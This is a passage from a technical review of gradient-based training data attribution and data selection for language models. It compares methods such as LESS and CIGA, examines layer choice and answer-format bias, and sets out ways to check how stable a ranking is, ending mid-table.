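Layer 3 has the longest updates, but rewording changes them so much that layer 2 scores highest. The updates in layers 1 and 2 are equally stable relative to their length, since σ is a fifth of μ in both. Layer 1 scores far lower only because its updates are short. Favoring long updates is odd in a method that then ranks the pool by cosine, which ignores length. Dividing σ by μ would measure more directly how stable the cosines are.

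CIGA next combines the gradient ranking with a second ranking, by text similarity, from a separate embedding model. If an example is at position R₁ in the gradient ranking and R₂ in the text ranking, its final score is

(1 − β) / (60 + R₁) + β / (60 + R₂)

The weight β is set once per task. It is larger when rewording an example changes its gradient a lot compared with the differences between examples, and smaller when the closest texts in the pool are very similar to the target.

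### How much CIGA gained

Gu and colleagues ran each selection method once with each of the five templates and reported the Jaccard overlap between the resulting top 5% lists, averaged over all pairs.

| Task | LESS, Llama-2-7B | CIGA, Llama-2-7B | LESS, Qwen3-4B | CIGA, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 41.4% | 42.4% | 62.8% | 50.0% |
| MMLU | 62.2% | 76.0% | 57.0% | 68.1% |
| BBH | 68.9% | 71.9% | 48.6% | 67.1% |
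| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.1% | 52.0% | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 22.6% | 49.3% | 18.5% | 36.6% |
| Average | 48.2% | 58.3% | 40.0% | 48.7% |

On Llama-2-7B, the averages mean that two lists share roughly 74% of their examples with CIGA and 65% with LESS. CIGA is an improvement, but about a quarter of its selection still depends on which template the developer used. On TyDi QA with Qwen, LESS was more stable than CIGA. Most of CIGA's gain came from its choice of layer, since its average overlap without the text ranking was still 56.4% on Llama and 47.0% on Qwen.

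Averaged over the five tasks, Llama scored 2.11 points higher when fine-tuned on CIGA's selections than on random selections, and Qwen scored 1.04 points higher. With LESS's selections, the gains over random were 0.66 points for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen. The difference between CIGA and LESS was statistically significant on Llama but not on Qwen.

The Llama result depends heavily on TyDi QA, which contributed 63% of the total gain over random selection. Gu and colleagues also used TyDi QA scores to choose the 0.7 in the layer formula. Changing it to 0.1, 0.4 or 1.0 lowered CIGA's average from 47.8 to between 46.7 and 47.0, close to the 46.4 for LESS. On the other four tasks, CIGA beat random selection by about 1 point and LESS did slightly worse than random, so the tuning doesn't explain all of CIGA's advantage.

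The reported drop from 74.1 GPU hours for LESS to 21.4 for CIGA is misleading as evidence that using one layer saves compute, because the LESS figure covers four checkpoints and CIGA uses one. Dividing the LESS figure by four gives about 18.5 hours, slightly less than CIGA's. Xia and colleagues found that using one checkpoint instead of four lowered LESS's average score from 49.3 to 47.8, compared with 46.0 for random selection.

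CIGA without its text ranking scored 0.8 points higher than LESS on Llama and 0.3 higher on Qwen, although it used only one checkpoint and one layer. These scores are better evidence for its choice of layer than the difference in compute is.

### The evidence for middle layers

CIGA always chose a layer near the middle or a little later, between layers 12 and 16 of Llama's 32 and between layers 18 and 23 of Qwen's 36. To test whether these layers select better data, Gu and colleagues selected data for MMLU using the gradients of one layer at a time, for every third layer of Llama-2-7B, and fine-tuned on each selection. The consistency score peaked near layer 15, within the range of layers that led to high MMLU scores, and the two scores followed broadly similar curves across layers. This result supports the layer rule but doesn't establish it, because the test covered only one task and one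 model.

Using more layers made little difference to the average task score. Averaging the cosines from the three or five layers with the highest consistency scores changed it by at most 0.19 points on Llama and 0.22 on Qwen, and the largest changes were improvements.

In *Select or Project?*, by contrast, Hinterleitner and colleagues found that the middle layers did worst on their harder test, where the model under study wrote its own answers. The two tests measure different things, so a layer can be useful for selecting thousands of examples but not for picking out one particular example from four others with similar wording.

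The table gives the average accuracy of each part of the network over all layers. With five candidates, guessing would score 20%.

| Part of the network | Reworded by another model | Answer from the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| MLP gate matrix | 99.2% | 25.6% |
| MLP up matrix | 99.1% | 24.7% |
| MLP down matrix | 99.3% | 23.5% |
| Attention query | 97.6% | 25.5% |
| Attention output | 99.2% | 24.5% |
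| Attention key | 91.6% | 20.8% |
| Attention value | 98.0% | 19.8% |
| Word embeddings | 99.3% | 23.1% |
| Full gradient | 99.3% | 21.8% |

The gate and up matrices both feed the MLP's inner layer, and the down matrix carries the result back to the hidden state. Matrix size doesn't explain the differences in results, since the four attention matrices are equally large and the embedding matrix has six times as many weights as an MLP matrix. The results raise a problem for the usual LoRA set-up. Many fine-tuning runs attach LoRA's small matrices to attention queries and values, but the value gradients did no better than guessing here.

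### Rebuilding cosines from stored numbers

Hinterleitner and colleagues asked whether it is better to keep a few of the model's 113 weight matrices or to randomly compress the whole gradient. The matrices have about 10³⁴ possible subsets, and a single gradient takes up 4.7 gigabytes, so they searched using the stored dot products described earlier.

Let a be the query's gradient and b a candidate's, with aₖ and bₖ the parts that belong to matrix k. For any subset S of the matrices,

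cos_S(a, b) = Σ aₖ · bₖ / √(Σ ‖aₖ‖² × Σ ‖bₖ‖²), with every sum over the matrices in S

In the earlier two-layer example, the dot product of the query and p is 3 in layer A and 2 in the other layer. The squared lengths are 1 in each layer for the query, and 25 and 4 for p. The cosine similarity is 3/√(1 × 25) = 0.60 for layer A alone and 5/√(2 × 29) = 0.66 for both layers, the same values as before. With 988 queries and five candidates each, the whole experiment needs only about 560,000 dot products between gradients, plus the squared lengths.

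The search adds one matrix at a time, so it evaluates at most 6,441 subsets. On the easier test, a subset with under 5% of the weights reached 99.8%, slightly higher than the full gradient.

Gradients randomly compressed to 1% of their original size reproduced the full gradient's cosines on the easier test with a similarity of at least 0.999. They also reproduced its mistakes, so they found the original example less often than the best subset did. However, the search that chose the subset, unlike random compression, could fit its choices to the test.

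The compute-time comparison was uneven too. Storing the dot products took about 4 GPU hours, and the random compression took over 900. But that compression kept 1% of the gradient, or about 12 million numbers, whereas LESS keeps 8,192. Compressing to the sizes developers normally use would take far less time.

### How far one layer departs from the full gradient

Schioppa (2024), in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, advises against using gradients from only some layers. For 4,096 pairs of examples, Schioppa computed the dot product of the two examples' gradients in GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, once with one layer and once with all layers, then correlated the two values over all pairs.

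| Part of GPT-2 | Correlation with the full gradient |
|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.16 |
| Layer 1 | 0.75 |
| Layer 2 | 0.89 |
| Layer 3 | 0.90 |
| Layer 4 | 0.89 |
| Layer 5 | 0.78 |
| Layer 6 | 0.38 |

In BART, a model with separate parts for reading and writing text, the correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.91. Randomly compressing GPT-2's full gradient to 8,192 numbers gave a correlation of 0.98. Compression is therefore better than choosing a layer for reproducing the full gradient's scores.

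Matching the full gradient's ranking may not be the right goal. Schioppa defends it on the grounds that gradient dot products track short-term changes in loss and that more elaborate methods build on them. But the full gradient ranked examples poorly in the harder test of Hinterleitner and colleagues, so a layer that ranks them differently may do better. The correlations also come from dot products, which favour layers with large gradients. A layer that contributes much of the total dot product will tend to correlate with it, whether or not the layer's own ranking is useful.

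In *LESSER*, Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) took gradients at the output head. These can be computed from just the residual and the last hidden state, so the method needs no backward pass through the model. It also skips the warm-up run. They selected 1,000 to 10,000 examples from a pool of about 197,000 and fine-tuned four models for five tasks. Extracting the gradients took 9.7 times less computation than for LESS.

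On average, the task scores were 1.3 points above or below those of LESS. Zhang and colleagues describe this as close tracking, which is fairly generous because the scores differed from those of random selection by only 2.6 points on average.

The more useful finding for attribution is that the two methods ranked individual examples differently but still chose groups that pushed the model in related directions. After subtracting a common average, the combined gradients of the two selections had a cosine similarity of 0.29, compared with 0.03 for a selection by hidden states and about zero for a random one. Good task scores from one layer therefore don't guarantee that its top-ranked examples match another layer's.

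Most of the evidence for using middle layers comes from CIGA. Vitel and Chhabra also often found middle layers better for filtering mislabelled data, but the best layers varied with the model and method.

### Separating the task from the answer format

Xia and colleagues say that LESS "goes beyond surface form cues" to find examples that need the same kind of reasoning as the target. Their main illustration is a Bengali question from TyDi QA. BM25 and hidden states retrieved Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech. LESS retrieved an English example that involved answering a question from a passage.

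The English example shares a skill with the Bengali one, but it also shares a format, since both ask for a short answer taken from a passage. Skill and format go together in most datasets, so we can't tell from the examples a method retrieves which of the two it responds to.

In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues varied them separately. They took five benchmarks: general-knowledge questions, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science questions, and predicting the output of computer code. They rewrote each one in seven answer formats, which fall into three classes:

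- Binary: True/False or Yes/No
- Four options: labelled A–D, 1–4, W–Z or a–d
- Structured: JSON, a text format for data, as in {"answer": "Paris"}

This gave 35 datasets, and they drew 64 examples from each. They computed each example's gradient on the answer tokens alone, and they left out the word embeddings and the output head so that shared answer words couldn't directly produce a match. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity of the gradients over all pairs of examples, one from each dataset.

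These averages need a correction, because some datasets have noisier gradients than others and would look unlike everything else. Suppose that each gradient, scaled to length one, is a mixture of a direction m that its whole dataset shares and random noise n:

g = √c m + √(1 − c) n

Two examples from the same dataset then have an average cosine of c. Two examples from different datasets, A and B, have an average cosine of √(c_A c_B) cos(m_A, m_B), because the noise cancels out. Dividing by the square root recovers the part of interest:

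cos(m_A, m_B) = average cosine between A and B / √(c_A c_B)

For example, if the average cosines are 0.04 within A, 0.09 within B and 0.024 between them, the corrected value is 0.024/0.06 = 0.4.

Averaged over eight models, the corrected cosine was near 0.4 between datasets with the same format but different tasks, and near zero between datasets with the same task but formats from different classes. A school mathematics problem with options A to D was thus more similar to a general-knowledge question with options A to D than to a mathematics problem with True/False answers. The pattern held for models from 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early pretraining to the finished chat model.

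In the invented example above, a corrected value of 0.4 can come from individual cosines of only a few hundredths. The finding is about what whole datasets have in common, and a ranking of single examples is much noisier. LESS combines the target examples of each subtask, which averages out some of their noise, but it doesn't do the same for the pool examples.

The choice of formats may also exaggerate the result. When the answer is a single letter, the loss covers little more than that letter, so the model can learn little from it beyond replying with a letter. In a worked solution to a mathematics problem, many tokens depend on the mathematics. None of the seven formats includes that kind of answer, so the near-zero figure may not apply to it.

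### The audit of LESS

Kim and colleagues then examined the selections that Xia and colleagues had released. They used simple rules to label each example's answer format, and the labels matched a human reader's on 27 of 30 examples. For each target, they divided the share of selected examples in the target's format by that format's share of the pool. The last column below is the product of the two figures before it.

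| Target | Format of its answers | Share of the pool | Over-representation | Share of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | about 3% |
| BBH | written-out reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | about 8% |
| TyDi QA | short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | about 48% |

LESS favoured the target's own format every time. The BBH figure is less certain than the others because it drops to 1.7 if every example from a source of worked solutions counts as written-out reasoning, including those the rules had labelled as long answers.

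Format can't be the whole explanation, though. LESS selected 13,533 examples for MMLU, enough to include all of the roughly 2,400 in the pool that had option letters, but it included only about 450 of them. Something else in the gradients determined which ones, and the audit doesn't show whether that was subject matter, reasoning or another surface feature.

Answer length can affect which examples are selected even when they are ranked by cosine similarity. Long answers made up 67.7% of the pool but only about 14% of the selection for MMLU, whose answers are single letters. Cosine similarity removes the direct effect of gradient magnitude, but it still reflects differences in gradient direction, which can also vary between short and long answers.

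### When format is what matters

Matching the format can be the right choice. Benchmarks often give no credit for a correct answer in the wrong form, so a model that learns to reply with a single letter can score higher on MMLU without knowing any more. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that format-matched data often improves scores and dispute only the claim that the gradients identify shared skills.

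The same is true of attribution. If a model answers "B", the examples that taught it to answer with a letter did influence that output. They should rank at the top for someone who wants to know why the model replies so tersely, but not for someone who wants to know where it learned a false fact. A cosine ranking may give both people much the same list.

A preference for format might also explain why Nayak and colleagues found that selecting data with gradients lowered the loss on target examples more reliably than it raised task scores. Part of the loss on an answer comes from its form, and a model can reduce that part without getting more answers right. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A direct test could measure the loss separately on the tokens that carry the answer's content.

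### Whether CIGA solves the problem

CIGA's templates change only the instructions and labels around an example, so the "surface-form bias" it targets is not the same problem, though it sounds similar. In all five MMLU templates, the answer is still an option letter after the words "The answer is:". The mathematics templates replace "Answer:" with "Solution:" or leave the answer as it is.

All five versions of an example have the same answer format, so CIGA can't detect the effect that Kim and colleagues measured. If a layer's gradients depended only on the answer format, its updates would be identical for all five versions, so σ would be zero and the layer would get no penalty for instability. If its updates were also long, CIGA would probably choose that layer. The resulting selection would be perfectly stable under rewording but would ignore what the examples are about.

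An example from Gu and colleagues shows that training data can match a task's format well and still have bad content. For a logic puzzle from BBH, CIGA's top-ranked training example was a step-by-step answer to a riddle about measuring water with two jugs. Gu and colleagues present this as a better choice than LESS's because its single-turn, step-by-step structure fits the puzzle. But the answer seems to be wrong. LESS's top-ranked example looks like a longer version of the same conversation, in which the assistant goes on to admit that its earlier answer was wrong.

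CIGA's text ranking may help a little, since text embeddings reflect a text's subject as well as its form. A more direct fix would be to add templates that change the answer format, such as by replacing the option letter with the full text of the answer. CIGA could then look for a layer that stays stable under that change too, though there may not be one. Kim and colleagues measured the gradient of all the layers together, so their results don't show whether the middle layers depend less on format than the others.

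## Checking whether a ranking is stable

When two layers rank different examples at the top, two comparisons can help an auditor judge how serious the difference is. One is how much rankings differ between entirely different attribution methods, and the other is how much a single method's rankings change after retraining.

### Agreement between methods

In November 2026, Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 attribution methods, which use gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or word overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and a set of facts altered to make attribution harder. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the methods on 1,000 random training documents.

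To compare the vectors behind two methods, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each method, the analyst makes a table of the dot products between every pair of documents and centres it. If K and L are the two centred tables, the usual formula is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is the cosine between the two tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers. Both tables have one row and one column per document, so CKA can compare a hidden state of a few thousand entries with a gradient of several million.

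To compare the scores, they used Spearman correlation, Kendall's τ and rank-biased overlap. Kendall's τ is the share of document pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Rank-biased overlap works down both lists from the top. If A₁ is the overlap of the two top-1 lists, A₂ that of the top-2 lists and so on, then

RBO = (1 − p)(A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

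The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. With p = 0.5, swapping the first two documents in one of two long, identical lists lowers their overlap from 1 to 0.5, while swapping the third and fourth instead lowers it only to 0.96. Spearman correlation would fall by the same tiny amount either way. Analysts often set p to about 0.9, which gives the first ten positions roughly 86% of the weight.

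The remaining measure, cross-method predictability, is how often one method's scores correctly predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Random guessing would be right half the time.

Methods of the same type mostly produced similar vectors and agreed on pairwise predictions. The paper's examples of close agreement include raw gradients and gradients scaled to length one. But rank correlation among the gradient methods was much weaker, and it was negligible between gradients and the influence function, although their vectors were similar.

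CKA can be high even when rank correlation is low, because CKA gives most weight to the largest entries. Suppose two methods give four documents the scores (100, 3, 2, 1) and (100, 1, 2, 3). The cosine between the two lists is 0.9996, but the Spearman correlation is only 0.2. With raw gradients, the largest entries usually come from a few documents with long gradients.

Methods of different types agreed much less. Predictability was consistently above 0.75 only within a type, and word overlap with text embeddings was the only combination across types to exceed 0.65. Gradients and hidden states therefore predicted each other's order at most 65% of the time.

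An appendix compares the top five documents from four methods, using Olmo 3 models. For each dataset and pair of methods, it includes the query document for which the two lists overlapped most. The table shows how many of the five documents the two lists shared for that query.

| Methods compared | Facts | Mathematics | Code | Reading | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients and hidden states | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
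| Raw gradients and text embeddings | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Raw gradients and BM25 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden states and text embeddings | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Hidden states and BM25 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Two unrelated top-five lists drawn from 1,000 documents share at least one document about 2.5% of the time. If Schoenegger and Roth picked the query with the most overlap from all 1,000 documents, chance alone would usually give that query one shared document and sometimes two. The lists from raw gradients and BM25 overlapped no more than that. The lists from raw gradients and hidden states overlapped more on some datasets, but for mathematics and reading they shared at most two documents on any query. These lists come from dot products of centred vectors, so cosine similarity might give different counts.

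The documents that gradients and hidden states agreed on often had a similar form. In the best case for instructions, both methods returned refusals worded almost exactly like the query. In mathematics, the two shared documents were the ones that didn't ask for step-by-step thinking. The two methods can therefore agree because of answer format, and such agreement tells us no more about content than a single method's result would.

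### Good pairwise predictions with low correlation

High predictability and negligible rank correlation would be incompatible if predictability were a simple count of matching pairs. An accuracy of a would then make Kendall's τ equal to 2a − 1, so an accuracy of 0.75 would mean a τ of 0.5, which is far from negligible.

The two measures can differ because the prediction uses a weight fitted separately for each query, and the weight can be negative. Suppose method B puts the documents in the same order as method A for one query and in the reverse order for another. The average rank correlation is zero, but with weights of 1 for the first query and −1 for the second, A's scores predict every pair correctly.

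Schoenegger and Roth conclude that a low rank correlation doesn't rule out using one method in place of another. This is little help to an auditor who has only method A's ranking and can't tell which queries need it reversed to match method B's. For those queries, using A's ranking as it is would put the examples that B ranks lowest at the top. An average doesn't show how often such reversals happened, so the Spearman correlation for each query is worth checking before treating two methods as interchangeable.

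In 2021, Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared methods using BERT and found considerably higher rank correlations than the newer study did. In both studies, influence functions agreed more with other gradient methods than with embedding similarity, and in the 2021 study their correlation with embedding similarity was close to zero. The higher correlations may be partly because the 2021 study used only last-layer gradients, which left far fewer weights for the methods to treat differently.

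To check whether the pattern of agreement depended on the model or task, Schoenegger and Roth arranged the methods in a tree for each setting, with the most similar methods on neighbouring branches, and then correlated the trees. When only the model changed, the average correlation between trees built from Spearman correlations, which compare the methods' rankings, ranged from 0.74 on mathematics to 0.95 on reading comprehension. But these trees had an average correlation of only 0.05 with trees built from CKA, which compares the methods' vectors, so whether two methods use similar vectors is almost no guide to whether they produce similar rankings.

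These comparisons used one random seed for fine-tuning, so they don't measure how much each method's ranking would change if the model were fine-tuned again with a different seed. Without that measurement, it's hard to know how much agreement to expect between two methods.

### Agreement between repeated runs

In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of stability on a tabular foundation model, a network that reads a table of labelled rows and predicts the labels of new ones. They trained a small model on 5,000 artificial prediction tasks, then ranked the tasks by how much each contributed to the model's average performance on 22 real datasets.

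In the table below, stability is the average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings from different seeds and checkpoints. The grouped figures come from combining the scores of tasks generated in the same way, such as those with missing values or misleading shortcuts, and ranking the groups. The last column shows how much further ROC-AUC fell after retraining without the top 10% of tasks than after retraining without a random 10%. A ROC-AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

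| Method | Stability, single tasks | Stability, grouped | Extra drop from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.002 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.001 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.005 |

The stability figures mix variation between checkpoints with variation between seeds. Checkpoints from the same run share much of their training, so their rankings should agree more than rankings from separate runs. The figures therefore don't show how much the rankings would change if only the seed changed. The query is also an average over 22 datasets, which probably makes the ranking more stable than one for a single answer.

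Grouping tasks may make a ranking more stable because tasks that teach much the same thing can swap places without changing their group's score. An auditor could likewise rank the sources of the training data instead of single documents. This ranking would be easier to reproduce, but it wouldn't identify which document to read or remove.

Rankings by hidden-state similarity were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.70 across variants, yet removing the top-ranked tasks reduced performance less than removing random ones. For TracIn and TRAK, the differences between removing top and random tasks are too small to mean much, because when Bouadi and colleagues removed a random 5% of the tasks four times, the resulting drops had a standard deviation of 0.004.

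### When length and direction trade places

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) directly tests whether the choice between gradient length and direction depends on the training run. It studies reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, called rollouts, and learns from the rewards they get. The experiment measured how well gradients picked out a labelled set of rollouts, after correcting for each text's fluency as measured by the model.

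In three runs with identical settings, gradient length identified the labelled rollouts in one run, gradient direction identified them in another, and both worked in the third. The direction score was 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in the three runs, where 0.5 is chance. Someone who compared dot products with cosines on only one of these runs could have reached any of three conclusions, depending on the run.

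The result changed even without a new seed. When the experimenters sampled new rollouts from the second run's checkpoint, the direction score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which they could no longer distinguish from guessing. All these scores are fairly close to 0.5, so the experiment shows how unreliable a weak signal can be and may not apply to stronger ones.

The runs also differed in how strongly they learned the behaviour, scoring 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7 on 20 test prompts. Part of the difference in attribution may therefore be real, because runs that learned the behaviour to different degrees may have learned it from different examples.

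*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces individual parts of a network, such as an attention head that continues repeated patterns, back to the training data. Its rankings stayed highly consistent when the seed changed. This tested their stability under incidental randomness in the attribution pipeline, which may be easier to achieve than stability when the model is retrained from scratch.

### Fragile methods and noisy tests

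*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) is the best-known warning about influence functions. It reports that influence estimates were fairly accurate for small image networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones, such as ResNet-50. Accuracy also depended on the test example and on weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights during training. "Fragile" here means that the estimates became inaccurate under some conditions, though a method with this problem could still return the same ranking every time.

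Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) reply in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that the procedures for checking the estimates may cause the apparent fragility. This could happen because retraining a network twice on the same data gives two different models, so the results used as the correct answer contain noise.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate how much this matters for the linear datamodelling score, which compares predicted and actual results over random subsets of the training data. Let v be the variance caused by the seed divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. If the experimenter averages R retrainings for each subset, the expected correlation is

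measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + v/R)

The formula applies to ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but seed noise lowers Spearman correlation in much the same way. Vary and colleagues estimated v at 3.43 for a small image classifier, 0.19 for BERT and 0.39 for GPT-2. The table shows the score a perfect attribution method would get.

| Model | One run per subset | Five runs per subset |
|---|---|---|
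| Image classifier | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

With one run per subset, even perfect predictions for the image classifier would look mediocre. Noise of this size could account for some of the errors Basu and colleagues found, but it would explain the worse results for deep networks only if those networks were also noisier.

An experimenter can correct for seed noise with only two retrainings per subset, which are enough to estimate the seed variance and remove it from the calculation. This approach estimated the result of a standard five-seed test with 2 to 5 times fewer retrainings than running all five seeds.

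Attribution scores also vary with the training run that produced the model. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023), Nguyen, Seo and Oh treat each score as a random quantity that varies between training runs. They found that the effect of a single example is often smaller than the variation from the starting weights and the order of the data. They advise trusting a score only when the example has a consistent effect across runs, which they found in only a few cases.

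Averaging over seeds can hide a real effect. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) look for training examples that change the whole distribution of a model's outputs. For instance, a model might give an answer a probability of 0.5 in every run when trained with a certain example, but 0.1 in half the runs and 0.9 in the rest when trained without it. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so a score for the average effect would be zero, even though the example made the model much more predictable.

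Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive influence functions as a limit of tracing an example's effect through the training steps, without assuming that the loss is convex. This new justification answers the objection that the usual derivation doesn't apply to neural networks, but it doesn't make a score from one run less noisy.

### Settings that change the result

The analyst's settings can matter as much as the random seed. Wang, Deng and colleagues varied the settings of several attribution methods and measured the linear datamodelling score with 50 retrained models (*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, 2025). In one version of the influence function, raising the damping constant from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the score.

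The effect of compression also depended on damping. Compressing gradients less should preserve more information, and it improved TRAK's results when damping was suitable but worsened them when damping was low. An analyst who changes only the compression at low damping might therefore wrongly conclude that compression helps.

The best settings also differed between models. Gradients from the fifth pass through the training data worked best for a small digit-recognition network but poorly for an image classifier. An analyst who uses a paper's default settings is assuming that the paper's model and data are similar to their own.

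Dividing by gradient length can substantially change a ranking. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) scored 200 fine-tuning examples by how they would change a simple model of when Llama-3.2-3B refuses requests. Scores divided by gradient length had a correlation of −0.80 with the raw scores.

Habibi and colleagues kept the raw scores partly because normalising them reversed the order they expected between harmful and harmless examples. That may have been the right choice, but since they used the expected order to choose the scores, it can't also count as evidence that the method works.

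A ranking can look stable as a whole while its top entries change. One study found this when ranking a language model's internal features, rather than training examples. The researchers refitted their model of refusals on different samples of prompts. The weights it gave to the features had cosine similarities of about 0.8 between samples, but the overlap between the five highest-weighted features ranged from 0.25 to 0.67.

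### What a proof can guarantee

A proof can give a limit on how much a ranking could change under stated assumptions, while repeated runs show only how much it changed in those runs. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) derives such limits for TRAK scores when the training data shift slightly.

They surround each score with an interval:

score ± ε × L

Here ε is the size of the shift and L is the most the score can change per unit of shift. If two examples' intervals don't overlap, no permitted shift can reverse their order, and the pair counts as certified.

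The difficulty is that L can be enormous. Let φ be an example's gradient (here of the model's output, not its loss) and Q the average of φφᵀ over the training data, with damping added. The TRAK score is

φ(z′)ᵀ Q⁻¹ φ(z)

Q⁻¹ magnifies directions in which the training gradients vary little. Suppose gradients have two entries, with variances of 1 and 0.0001, and ignore the damping. If the query gradient is (1, 0.01) and the training example's gradient is (1, 0), the score is 1. Adding 0.01 to the first entry of the training example's gradient raises the score to 1.01, but adding 0.01 to the second raises it to 2, because Q⁻¹ multiplies that entry by 10,000.

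Under the ordinary Euclidean distance, these two changes are the same size, so L has to allow for the second. In the network that Li, Li and Chen studied, the largest variance was 271,000 times the smallest. The Euclidean value of L was about 77 million. The intervals were therefore so wide that they all overlapped, and the Euclidean analysis certified 0% of pairs.

Their alternative measures a shift relative to the normal variation in each direction:

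distance(z₁, z₂) = √((φ(z₁) − φ(z₂))ᵀ Q⁻¹ (φ(z₁) − φ(z₂)))

In the example, the change to the first entry now has size 0.01 and the change to the second has size 1. Both changes move the score by 1 per unit of distance, so the second no longer dominates. On the real network, L fell to about 1 million, and the method certified 68.7% of pairs.

The two analyses use the same TRAK ranking but differ in which shifts count as small. A shift in a low-variance direction now uses up far more of the allowance ε, so the certificate excludes many of the shifts that made the Euclidean bound useless. Excluding them is reasonable if new data vary in the same way as the old, but less so if someone adds unusual examples. The share of certified pairs also depends on ε, because a larger allowance widens every interval.

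The experiment was a favourable case because Li, Li and Chen took a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained only its final linear layer, with 5,130 weights, on CIFAR-10. The analysis also depends on a linear approximation of the network. It doesn't cover retraining the network or changing the layer or similarity measure, any of which could reverse the order of a certified pair.

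Another step in the algorithm weakens the guarantee for unusual queries. The bound grows with the query's self-influence, φᵀQ⁻¹φ, which can be very large when the query is unlike the training data. The algorithm caps the query's self-influence at twice the largest self-influence in the training set. When the cap applies, the intervals are narrower than the theorem requires, so the algorithm can certify pairs that the theorem doesn't cover, although Li, Li and Chen call the cap conservative.

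High self-influence is a useful warning sign because training examples with high values have the widest intervals. After Li, Li and Chen mislabelled 10% of the training images, the 20% of images with the highest self-influence included 94.1% of the mislabelled ones. ℓ-relative influence also reduces the scores of examples with high self-influence the most.

### A step-by-step check

An auditor can find out how much a particular ranking depends on the layer and similarity measure without a proof:

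1. Choose the queries and a baseline method before looking at any ranking. Schoenegger and Roth warn that people could otherwise pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Keep the text of each query fixed, because a newly sampled answer would add another source of variation.
2. Change the layer, the normalisation and the similarity measure one at a time, returning to the baseline in between. Replacing a dot product with a cosine also normalises the vectors, so use the normalisation step to test something else, such as centring. Include layers that are far apart, since neighbouring ones tend to give similar scores.
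3. For each query, compute the Spearman correlation with the baseline ranking and count the examples that the two top-k lists share. Set k to the number of examples someone will actually read.
4. Repeat the fine-tuning with other seeds and make the same comparison between the baseline rankings from each run. Then work out what chance would give. Two unrelated rankings of n examples share k²/n of their top k on average, and their Spearman correlation is usually within 2/√(n − 1) of zero.
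5. Take the examples that enter or leave the top k when a choice changes the list more than a new seed does. Test those examples by further training.

The following numbers are invented. An auditor has 100 training examples and plans to read the top ten. The baseline ranking uses the cosine similarity between gradients from a middle layer.

- With a new seed, the examples in positions 9 and 10 swap places with those in 11 and 12, and positions 51–75 swap with 76–100.
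- With a late layer, positions 4–10 swap with 11–17.
- With a dot product, positions 1 and 2 swap with 11 and 12.
- With centred gradients, positions 10 and 11 swap.

| Change from the baseline | Spearman correlation | Shared in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| New seed | 0.81 | 8 |
| Late layer | 0.996 | 3 |
| Dot product | 0.998 | 8 |
| Centring | 1.000 | 9 |
| Unrelated ranking | about 0 | about 1 |

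For the late layer, 14 examples each move seven places, so the squared rank differences sum to 14 × 49 = 686. The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 686 / (100 × 9,999), or 0.996.

Using the late layer replaces seven of the top ten examples, which are the ones someone will read. Changing the seed mostly reorders the bottom half of the list, which nobody will look at. Judged by correlation alone, however, the layer change looks harmless and the seed change looks like the bigger problem.

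The dot product replaces the top two examples, while a new seed replaces the last two. The number of shared examples is the same in both cases, so that count gives no sign that the choice of similarity measure matters much here. Rank-biased overlap would show the difference because it gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

One query and one extra seed aren't enough to tell whether switching to the late layer changes the list more than a new seed does. Five seeds give ten pairs of runs to compare, and 20 queries let the auditor check whether the layer has the larger effect for nearly all of them or whether one odd query produced the difference. If different seeds already give very different top tens, it is better to average scores over several models before comparing layers.

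In the invented example, seven training examples are selected only when using the middle layer and another seven only when using the late one. A tail-patch test on each of these 14 is a quick first check. Retraining takes longer but measures the effect over a full run. The auditor retrains without each group of seven in turn, then without a random seven as a control, and uses the same set of seeds for every condition, as Bouadi and colleagues did.

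Suppose five runs in each condition give the query's answer these average probabilities:

| Removed | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 |
| Seven random examples | 0.59 |
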